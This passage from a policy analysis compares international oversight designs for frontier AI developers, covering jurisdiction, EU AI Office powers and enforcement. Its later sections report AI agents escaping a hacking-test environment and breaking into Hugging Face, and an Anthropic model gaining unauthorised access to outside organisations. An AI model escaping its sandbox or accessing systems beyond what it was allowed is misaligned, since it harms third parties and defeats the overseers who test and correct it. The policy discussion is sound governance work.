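| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some, but cannot veto a report | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
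| Other limits on publication | None announced | Nothing from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Can the evaluators disclose how redactions affected their conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR's first large report after Anthropic's announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This supports Trager and colleagues on an important point, since the best evidence about risk was also, by the company's account, useful to competitors.

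The access still made criticism possible. A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

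Competing AI developers can also trust the same outsider with confidential information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. An international inspectorate would similarly need to handle several rivals' secrets at once.

But all of these companies took part voluntarily and agreed to the terms. The evaluators cannot refuse a licence or stop a training run. They also don't have to report to foreign governments, which is probably the biggest difference from an international agency.

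If an agency applied Anthropic's test for redactions to its reports on American developers, China would receive the conclusions but not the evidence that might help Chinese companies. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Chinese officials could not assess such evidence themselves, so they would have to trust the inspectors' judgement. Sending them all the evidence would cause the leak that Anthropic feared.

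An agency could at least have the same right as the evaluators to disclose when redactions matter. It might report that a developer had passed, that the conclusion depended heavily on evidence it could not share, and who had asked it to withhold that evidence. Other governments could then decide how much weight to give the result.

### Why a small state might invite inspectors

A country with a single frontier developer may take a different view from the US, because it would have to recruit engineers who could earn far more in industry, protect the developer's files from hackers and keep up with every change to the international standard. If ten such countries each needed eight engineers, as the imaginary country that failed its audit did, they would need 80 in total. A shared team of 30 might do the same work, since most developers are not preparing a large training run in any given week.

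A small state might accept the offer in Trager and colleagues' plan to have the agency monitor its developers. To keep its certificate, it would have to act on what the agency found. Foreign engineers would enter private buildings, but at the government's invitation. The state might well prefer this to paying for a regulator it couldn't staff.

Certification would not necessarily leave a country freer. The agency could not give orders to the country's government, but the threat of losing foreign customers and chip supplies could be just as coercive.

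But small states have their own reason to worry about leaks. If the agency recruited its specialists mainly from the countries that lead the field, the methods of a small state's only developer could reach much larger competitors. Trager and colleagues suggest that the agency's governing body elect staff for limited terms, with regional quotas. The quotas would spread the jobs more fairly, but because of the limited terms, inspectors would regularly go home with what they had learned.

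## Developers that operate in several countries

A state's certificate covers its own territory, but a developer can spread its work over several countries. Suppose a company has its legal seat in Singapore and its researchers in London, trains its models on rented chips in Malaysia, and sells them mainly in Brazil. Companies spread out like this for ordinary reasons such as tax, recruitment and cheap electricity. Even if the agency certified all four states, someone would still have to decide which regulator is responsible for the company.

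The training happens in two places, because engineers in London plan and start the run while chips in Malaysia carry it out. States could make the developer answer to the state where it has its legal seat, where its training team works, where the data centre is, or where it sells its products.

### Which state answers

If the legal seat determines which state regulates the company, that state is Singapore. The regulator there might find a registered office with a director and an accountant, but no researchers and no chips. It could demand documents and cancel the company's licence, but it couldn't enter the London laboratory. The company could also move its legal seat out of Singapore by filing papers elsewhere. Licensing is duplicated because large groups consist of many companies. If local subsidiaries employ the researchers, rent the chips and sell the product, each of the other three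 states also has a company to license.

A rule based on where the training team works would put the UK in charge. British officials could question the people who know most about the model, but they could not check for themselves that the hardware in Malaysia matched the plan. Engineers can also start a training run from anywhere with an internet connection. If half the team worked in Toronto, Canada would have an equal claim and the company would have to explain the same run to both governments.

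If the data centre's location determined which state was responsible for the model, Malaysia would be responsible. Its regulator could count the chips, read the power meters and, if necessary, have the electricity cut off, but it would lose most of this control once training ended. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in under half an hour. The company would then run the model in data centres near its customers, perhaps in ten countries, and each of those countries would become responsible for a model whose training it had not monitored.

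The place of sale is the hardest connection to avoid, since the company needs customers. But Brazil's authority would begin only when the product arrived, so it would have no say over a dangerous experiment in London, a theft from the Malaysian data centre or a model that the company kept for its own use. This rule also duplicates the most work. If a proper assessment takes four specialists three months, assessing a single model sold in 60 countries would take 60 person-years.

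The plan by Trager and colleagues uses all four connections. Its company licence corresponds to the legal seat, its model licence to the training team, its data-centre licence to the site of the chips, and its import rule to the place of sale. If all four states held certificates, each regulator would see its own part of the company, but possibly none would see the whole. For example, Malaysia might record a training run twice as large as the one the UK had approved, and neither would know about the mismatch unless they shared their records.

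The international standard would therefore have to name a lead regulator and require the others to send it their findings. The best choice is probably the regulator of the state where the company's senior managers actually make decisions, because those managers can order a training run stopped anywhere in the group and are harder to move than a registered office.

### One file for the whole group

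An agency with direct oversight could keep a single file on the company, which would then have to explain its model only once. The agency's staff would see the training plan from London, the chip records from Malaysia and the sales from Brazil together, and would notice at once if the training run was twice as large as planned.

Inspectors would still need the host state's consent to enter each site. If Malaysia had not joined the treaty, they could interview the engineers and test the finished model but could not see the hardware that trained it. They could then refuse to license any training run at a site they cannot enter. That refusal would take effect only where a member state enforced it, so either the UK would have to stop its residents from starting the run or Brazil would have to keep the model out.

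Direct oversight also needs a rule for assigning responsibility to governments. Under the MIRI treaty, a company in Montreal would have to apply through the Canadian government. For a company with engineers in London and chips in Malaysia, the rule would have to settle which government files the application and which one punishes the company if it starts without approval.

### Moving to a lenient state

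Companies already have some freedom to choose whose rules they follow. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) describe consistent rules between countries as a way to prevent "regulatory venue shopping" by international companies. They also note that these companies may not know whether a particular state's or province's rules apply to them.

How easily a developer could choose its regulator depends on the rule that decides which country regulates it. If the rule is based on the developer's legal seat, lawyers can move that in a few weeks or months. If it is based on where the researchers work, the developer would have to persuade several hundred people to emigrate, which is harder. If it is based on where the computing is done, the developer would have to find another data centre with enough power and chips. A developer cannot move its customers, so a rule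 based on their location would be the hardest to get around.

Conditional market access would deter developers from moving to an uncertified state, but would do much less to stop them from moving to the most lenient certified one. That state's laws would meet the minimum standard, but its regulator might be slow, friendly to business or short of engineers. Several developers might settle there between audits, so a regulator built for one small company could be responsible for five large ones by the time the auditors returned.

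If the agency certified states, it could audit a state again whenever a frontier developer moved there. Alternatively, the developer's former regulator could remain responsible for any model whose training began on its territory, so that the developer could not escape an investigation by leaving partway through. Under direct oversight, the agency would keep its file on a developer that moved between member states, but its inspectors would lose access if the developer moved to a state outside the treaty.

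### Published models, borrowed models and divided training runs

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and modify them. Suppose the company in the example publishes its model's weights, and a programmer in a fifth country removes the model's safety training. Under EU rules, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

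For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is therefore 2 × 10²⁵. A thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about 19 months to reach it. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that compute, so the programmer would usually fall far below the threshold. The rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, as intended, but the compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much more dangerous the modification has made it.

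Under either design, a regulator or an agency could refuse permission to publish a model, but neither could recall the copies once it was published. Many states have also done little to prepare for this problem. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's survey had relatively stable arrangements for an area of work that includes oversight of open-source AI. The survey also found clear gaps in how countries share information about risks with each other.

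The import rule that Trager and colleagues propose would also affect products that contain someone else's model. If a Portuguese firm built hospital scheduling software on a model from an uncertified state, the rule would keep the software out of certified states, even if the firm had done nothing wrong.

The EU instead holds one of the firms involved responsible. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission's guidelines treat a model that its developer sold only abroad as entering the EU market when another firm puts it into a product there. The original developer must then meet the EU's duties, unless it had explicitly excluded use in the EU, in which case the duties pass to the firm that built the product.

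This keeps trade open, but the Portuguese firm might have to document the training of a model it did not train. The firm would probably have to get the information from the developer or switch to another model. The guidelines are also not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

A training run split between countries is easier to hide from national regulators. Trager and colleagues suggest example thresholds of 10²⁴ operations for a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre. If a developer rented 900 H100s in each of two countries and used both sites to train one model, each site would perform 8 × 10²³ operations in about 26 days. The run would then exceed the model threshold by 60%, but each regulator would see a data centre too small to license and a run too small to report. Distance between the sites would slow the training, but methods that let them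 exchange data less often reduce the delay.

Lawmakers can partly close this loophole by counting all the compute that goes into a model, wherever it is used. The EU does this when it decides which models need the strictest rules. When a consortium trains a model, the coordinator or the consortium itself is usually responsible under the Commission's guidelines, so members cannot shift responsibility to one another.

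Someone must still add up the figures. Direct oversight has a clear advantage here because one agency would receive declarations from both countries. An agency that certified states could achieve much the same result with a shared register in which national regulators recorded every large customer of their data centres, including those below the licensing threshold. Some countries would first have to change their confidentiality laws.

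### Ships and the flags they fly

Shipping has dealt with lenient states for about a century. A ship must follow the law of the state where it is registered, and a Greek owner can register a ship in Liberia even if it trades between China and Chile. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but many registries ask for little more than a fee and some documents. Critics call the flags of these registries "flags of convenience". Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage.

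In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled over 200,000 tonnes of oil. France suffered the damage but had not been responsible for the ship's safety. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which they inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results.

Inspectors visit high-risk ships roughly every six months and low-risk ships every two or three years. They apply the same standards to ships from states that have not signed the relevant treaties, so an owner gains nothing by registering a ship in one of those states. A ship that is detained repeatedly can be banned from the whole region.

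The inspections also gave registries a reason to improve, because shipowners avoid flags that lead to delays. Liberia now has a good inspection record in Europe. So a registry can be cheap and popular without being careless, as long as someone else checks its ships. When the IMO later made audits of flag states compulsory, the inspections continued.

The place-of-sale rule is the AI equivalent of port inspection, with importing states pooling their test results instead of each testing every model. But a port inspector can board a ship and inspect its engine, whereas Brazil's regulator could only question a model over the internet, while everything important about its training remained in London and Malaysia. Importing states could compensate by refusing any model whose developer would not show them its records. A group of large markets could probably insist on this, though a small market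 acting alone could not.

### How BCCI escaped its supervisors

Supervisors in a bank's home state share the work of overseeing it with supervisors in the host states where it has branches or subsidiaries. Central bankers in Basel drew up principles for this in 1975, after the failure of a German bank, Herstatt, caused losses abroad. A 1983 revision made the home supervisor responsible for reviewing the whole group's accounts together. Host supervisors monitor the bank's operations in their own territory and pass on information.

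The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed how a company could defeat the arrangement. Its holding company was in Luxembourg and owned two main banks, one in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, while its managers ran the business largely from London. BCCI operated in about 70 countries. Until 1987 the two banks had different auditors, and neither auditor saw the complete accounts.

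Luxembourg was formally BCCI's home state, but BCCI did almost none of its business there, and Luxembourg law did not treat the holding company as a bank. BCCI's managers worked in London, but the Bank of England regarded Luxembourg as the lead supervisor. In the late 1980s, supervisors from several countries began meeting as a "college" to share what they knew. This helped, but no member had authority over the whole BCCI group. Regulators closed BCCI in July 1991, after auditors had found massive fraud. It owed creditors more than $10 billion.

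The changes that followed answer several of the questions about AI developers. In 1992 the Basel Committee of banking supervisors agreed that a capable home authority should supervise each international bank as a single group. A bank would need consent from both its home and its host supervisor before opening abroad, and a host could refuse if it thought the home supervisor inadequate. In 1995 the EU required banks to have their head office in the same member state as their registered office. The euro area has since gone further for its largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly.

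An AI standard could borrow all three of the earlier rules. The developer in the example would have to move its legal seat to London or its management to Singapore, and the regulator there would be responsible for the whole group. Malaysia could refuse to let the company rent chips until Malaysian authorities were satisfied with that regulator. This would close the gap left by relying on a registered office, but it would also concentrate responsibility in the few countries where AI companies have their headquarters. If one of those governments protected its leading companies from scrutiny, the host countries' only option would be to bar the company concerned.

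### The European Commission as a direct supervisor

The EU has avoided part of this problem by centralizing supervision. The AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise providers of general-purpose AI models, including frontier developers, and the Commission's AI Office carries out this supervision. A provider in California therefore deals with one supervisor instead of 27, although national authorities can ask the Commission to act.

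The duties in the EU's AI Act apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that provider is based, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Most providers from outside the EU must first appoint a representative there. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes that models above that level pose "systemic risk", and their providers must assess and reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

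Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Its powers are considerable inside the EU but weaker beyond it:

| Power | What the Commission can do | Limit outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents and answers | It cannot search a foreign office for whatever a reply leaves out |
| Evaluation | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts | Its staff need the host state's permission to enter a data centre |
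| Measures | Require a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The provider can go on selling the model elsewhere |
| Fines | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A company with no assets in the EU may be able to avoid paying |

For a provider with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for withholding information or refusing access to a model.

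The terms of access go well beyond what Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily given evaluators. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, at every level that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the law, before it opens formal proceedings.

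The European Commission has used these powers cautiously so far, and calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice". It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On 11 September a spokesman said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

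Two incidents from the summer have become a test of how far the law reaches. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews reported in October that the Commission is investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

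*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked for more information in November. It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission had apparently only asked questions by then, because an open letter that month urged it to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

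### Why the EU is only a partial model

The incidents have exposed a weakness in rules that apply only once a product is sold. The AI Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider puts it on the market or into service. Constantin cites lawyers who say this exempts the companies' testing. If they are right, the Commission could require safeguards for the model that customers use but not for a more capable one that escapes from a laboratory before release.

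Others read the law more broadly. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings under which the Act could cover models that a company uses only internally. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, argues that the research exemption ends once a company puts a model to use, even if only its own staff use it. On one reading, the Act would apply if an American developer sent an internal model's output to employees in Dublin. The Commission's guidance also treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance when a company needs the model to provide a service to others. None of these interpretations clearly covers a safety test in California that goes wrong, and the courts have not yet ruled on the question.

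The Commission also has advantages that a world agency would lack. EU law binds companies directly, and national courts across the bloc apply it. Member states gave up some powers through treaties they had been building for decades. Above all, the Commission controls access to a market of about 450 million people, so a provider that ignores it could lose a lot of business. A world agency would have no market of its own, so it could exclude a developer only if its members agreed.

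Staffing may limit even the Commission. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In the November open letter, which Pour Demain helped to organise, signatories complained that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

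The Commission does not think its own powers are enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in November that incidents like the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and are likely to recur, and that the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. In a global system of jurisdictional certification, the EU would count as one certified jurisdiction, with the Commission as its regulator. The Commission has shown, at least on paper, that a supranational body can supervise foreign developers directly, but it has done so using the power of a single large market.

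### Accepting another state's approval

Mutual recognition could remove much of the duplication. Each certified state would accept the others' decisions, so a developer could sell in all of them after one full assessment. If ten developers each sold one model in ten countries, regulators would carry out ten assessments instead of a hundred. Faveri and colleagues make a similar case for writing the same standards into different countries' laws, which they expect to help trade and make it easier for new companies to enter the market.

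When countries rely on one regulator's approval, its mistakes can spread to all of them, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. AI developers may also be able to choose their regulator, so the most lenient one could approve a large share of the world's models.

Importing states could keep the right to reopen an approval. If they did not have to give a reason, they would soon be repeating one another's work again. A narrower rule would require them to cite specific evidence, such as a failed test or a serious incident, and share it with the regulator that gave the approval.

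Europe's privacy law has a version of this safeguard. A company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator where it has its main establishment, which for several American technology companies is Ireland. Other national regulators can object to a draft decision, and a joint board settles the dispute. When the Irish regulator investigated WhatsApp, it proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other regulators objected, the board agreed with them on important points, and the final fine was €225 million. The safeguard worked, but the case took almost three years, long enough for a frontier developer to release several generations of models.

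## Whether either design could be enforced

The regulators in the WhatsApp case had a law, a joint board and the power to fine. An international AI agency would start with less. Enforcing its rules would require someone to detect a possible breach, someone with authority to confirm it, and someone to impose a penalty that the offender wants to avoid. Critics expect each design to fail at one or more of these stages, and the designs' proposers concede some of the criticisms.

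### Detecting a breach

An agency that certifies states would visit them only occasionally, while developers can change a model within weeks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities move in cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work. If the agency audited each state every three years, 1.5 to 6 of those cycles would pass between audits.

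Supporters of certification can reply that catching the developer is the national regulator's job, and that the auditors can ask questions between visits. Trager and colleagues note that ICAO can send a state a mandatory request for information about part of its safety system. An AI agency could do the same whenever it had concerns about a new model.

Certifying states works if their regulators want to find problems. A government that hopes its own company will win the AI race may not want its regulator to find any. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A regulator that delayed the top American developer by three months would lose half of that lead. Officials could obstruct oversight without lying to the auditors, by leaving posts vacant or handling files slowly. The auditors' best defence is evidence from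 outside the government, such as records of chip sales or complaints from a developer's employees.

Inspectors with direct access would see more at declared sites, but the host state has to let them in, and they have to understand what they are looking at. Low pay is part of the staffing problem, and so are term limits. The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years in the job, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that it is already losing expertise as a result.

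Still, a few good people can achieve a lot. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days to investigate how its agents had behaved in a hacking incident, and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had agreed to the visit and could redact the report. An agency with a few dozen such people and a legal right of entry might be able to enforce certification, but it would first have to recruit them.

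Undeclared computing would be hard to find under either design. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips before the US Justice Department broke it up. At the prices Scher gives for H100s, that is roughly 4,300 to 6,400 chips, enough for at least four data centres above the 1,000-chip licensing threshold. Developers can also rent computing in another country, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes as a way around checks that depend on location.

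Governments' own satellites and other intelligence may be the best way to find hidden sites. Some arms control treaties protect this kind of surveillance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that forbid interfering with it and seven that forbid concealment, all in treaties between two states. They would like a multilateral AI treaty to protect it too, which would be new. Either design could include such a clause.

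### Deciding that it is a breach

If the agency certified states, its board would decide whether a state had failed to meet its standards. If the leading AI states held reserved seats on the board, an offender among them could vote on its own case and lobby the other members. Barring the accused state from voting would help a little. The agency could also issue certificates that expire after two years unless the board renews them. A government protecting an offender would then have to gather the votes to renew its certificate, instead of the offender's critics having to gather the votes to revoke it.

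Under direct oversight, some rules are easier to apply than others. A training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations plainly breaks a limit of 10²⁴. A ban on dangerous models is much harder to apply, because two honest inspectors could disagree about what a model can do, and the developer's government would side with whichever inspector it preferred.

An agency modelled on the IAEA would refer serious cases to the UN Security Council. A decision there needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members, including the US and China, can veto it. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it may vote when the Council considers sanctions or force. The US or China could therefore veto sanctions against itself. Trager and colleagues call referral "highly politicized" and argue that AI needs faster responses.

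A permanent member can also use its veto to protect friendly governments. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that had just blamed Syria's government for a sarin attack. In 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

The OPCW's members got around the first of these vetoes in June 2018, when they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify who had used chemical weapons. An AI agency's members could likewise decide by majority vote, without the Security Council. The Council might still help against smaller offenders. Trager and colleagues observe that its permanent members share an interest in preventing global catastrophes and in stopping smaller actors from threatening them. All five voted for sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test.

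### Imposing a cost

An agency that licenses developers has no police, so a training run would continue if the host state ignored a stop order. Scher and colleagues accept that their methods for detecting secret violations cannot prevent open ones. Other members would have to respond, starting with diplomacy and sanctions.

Enforcers might have little time to respond if a country defied the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the country could use the chips in its monitored data centres to move quickly. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Chips that the agency could disable remotely would be the best answer, but a 2025 estimate was that they would take two to five years to develop.

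Sanctions usually take longer than 29 days, even when they work. In March 2002 the US imposed tariffs on imported steel. The WTO ruled against them, the EU threatened to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods, and President Bush withdrew the tariffs in December 2003. So other countries can make the US comply with a trade ruling, but here it took 21 months. The US has since blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

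Certification relies on trade penalties from the start, but software crosses borders more easily than aircraft, which have to land where officials can see them. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards unmonitored channels, such as models they run on their own computers.

A trade ban can work without stopping every copy of a model. Most frontier developers need paying customers, and a government can forbid the banks, hospitals and software companies in its territory to pay a particular developer. A student who secretly downloads the model brings the developer no revenue. The ban would hurt a company that sells access to its models much more than one that gives them away.

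Another, more important difference between aviation and AI is how well a ban protects the country that imposes it. After a Russian airliner from Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in the Sinai desert in 2015, the UK stopped all flights to and from the resort. Trager and colleagues use this to show how one country can act alone and others may follow. The British government had a good reason to accept the cost because it was protecting its own passengers. A country that bans a badly regulated model protects its users from that model, but a disaster in a foreign laboratory could still reach them. To reduce that danger, enough countries would have to join the ban to make the developer change its behaviour.

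### If the leading state looks away

Suppose the US leads in AI and has joined the agreement, but its government knowingly lets the country's largest developer train a model without the required safety tests.

Under certification, the agency would probably find out late, perhaps from an employee or from chip records that did not match the regulator's files. The board would have to withdraw the US certificate, and the other members would have to stop buying American AI. Under direct oversight, resident inspectors might find out within days. The agency would order the developer to stop, but the US would ignore the order, and the inspectors might have to leave.

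From there the two stories are much the same, because only other governments have any leverage left. Each has something to gain by not using it:

| State | What it could do | What it gains by looking away |
|---|---|---|
| China, as the closest rival | Publish its intelligence and ban the developer's products | An excuse to stop enforcing the rules against its own developers |
| Taiwan and the Netherlands, as hardware suppliers | Withhold advanced chips or the machines that make them | Continued sales and, for Taiwan, American military support |
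| The EU, as a large customer | Close its market and fine the developer | The best models for its businesses, and no trade war |
| A small importing state | Join a ban | Cheap AI services and good relations with Washington |

A small calculation shows why they might all wait. Suppose the untested model adds a 1-in-500 chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion, an expected loss of $20 billion. A country that would suffer 5% of the damage has an expected loss of $1 billion. Banning American AI until the US gives in would cost that country $700 million.

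If ten such countries act together and succeed, each is $300 million better off than if nobody had acted. A country that acts alone pays $700 million and changes nothing. If nine are enough, the tenth does best by staying out, since it avoids the danger without paying for the ban.

Making trade restrictions a condition of certification would discourage this kind of waiting, but that rule is weakest against a large state, because other states may leave with it. Enforcement would still be difficult if China were the offender. The US and its partners already restrict sales of advanced chips to China, so they have less left to withhold, although they could offer to relax those controls.

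The members could choose a smaller penalty, such as leaving the US certificate in place and refusing only the offending developer's new models. If that cut each country's cost from $700 million to $100 million, more governments would probably join. Governments have acted against a leading state's regulator before, when China and the EU grounded the Boeing 737 MAX ahead of the FAA. But the 737 MAX was a single product that airlines could temporarily replace. It is hard to imagine most governments cutting off all American or Chinese AI over one developer.

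This problem would arise under any agreement, as would secret data centres, published models and states that never join, so none of these is a reason to prefer one design. The designs differ in how good the evidence would be. The US would find it harder to deny a report from inspectors inside the company than an auditor's opinion of its regulator, and expelling the inspectors would itself look suspicious. Certification, at least in its mandatory version, would make violations easier to penalise, because members' laws would already contain the penalty. After an inspector's report, members might still have to negotiate one.

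### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The agents reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no other effect on its customer-facing models or applications.

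The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI publicly named its own models as the culprits on 21 July. How early an international agency would have known depends on its reporting rules and on what its inspectors were watching:

| Arrangement | Who would have learned of it, and when | Likely response |
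|---|---|---|
| Certification, with a reporting rule like California's | The agency, from the news on 21 July | Ask the US to explain and bring forward an audit |
| Certification, with a reporting rule like the EU's | The US regulator, within days of OpenAI's discovery, and then the agency | The regulator could suspend the tests |
| Direct oversight that only counts chips and training compute | The agency, from the news on 21 July | Send inspectors to OpenAI |
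| Direct oversight with live access to test records | Resident inspectors, possibly during the attack | Stop the tests, warn Hugging Face and secure the evidence |

California officials said the incident fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. If the US had been a certified state with that rule, OpenAI could have followed the law and its regulator might never have learned of the incident.

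OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

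Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, notes that the public has learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. It recommends compulsory reports on near misses and on incidents during training, testing and internal use. An agency of either kind could include this requirement in its standard. The requirement would matter more under certification, because off-site auditors depend on reports.

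Inspectors who only counted training compute would probably have missed the attack, because OpenAI was testing models it had already trained. Inspectors who could read the test records might have noticed it, but OpenAI's own staff could read them too, and the attack still lasted four days.

Direct oversight would have helped most in the following week. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face whose models were responsible. An agency that knew could have warned Hugging Face at once and begun investigating without waiting for an invitation. The Decoder reports that METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, and that METR thinks a full independent investigation could take weeks or months.

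### California's lawsuit

The strongest legal response so far has come from below the national level. On 16 November, 130 days after the attack began, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public and developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

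California can issue subpoenas and go to its own courts, which neither kind of international agency could do without a government's help. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

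The fines may be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its company. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, although it could count violations differently. The larger threat is a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the alleged violations.

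An agency that certified the US would have to decide whether to count California's efforts. It probably should, since OpenAI would have to obey a court order whichever government had asked for it. California's SB 53 has also inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. In September California's governor ordered new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

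But the agency could no longer rely on California if Congress overrode state AI laws, as the draft Senate bill would. The US might then fail an audit it would have passed a year earlier, even if federal officials were as careful as before.

### What technology can verify in 2026

Some checks are possible without new chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company renting out the computing power confirms that the developer has given notice before it supplies the chips. Under certification, the agency could compare these notifications with chip records and rely less on what the regulator reports. Under direct oversight, the notifications could go straight to the agency.

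The board also mentions software records that are hard to falsify. For example, a developer could calculate a short code from each day's logs and send it to the auditors. If anyone later changed the logs, the code would no longer match. This would be especially useful to auditors who certify states, because they may arrive months after the event. The code would not reveal anything the developer never logged.

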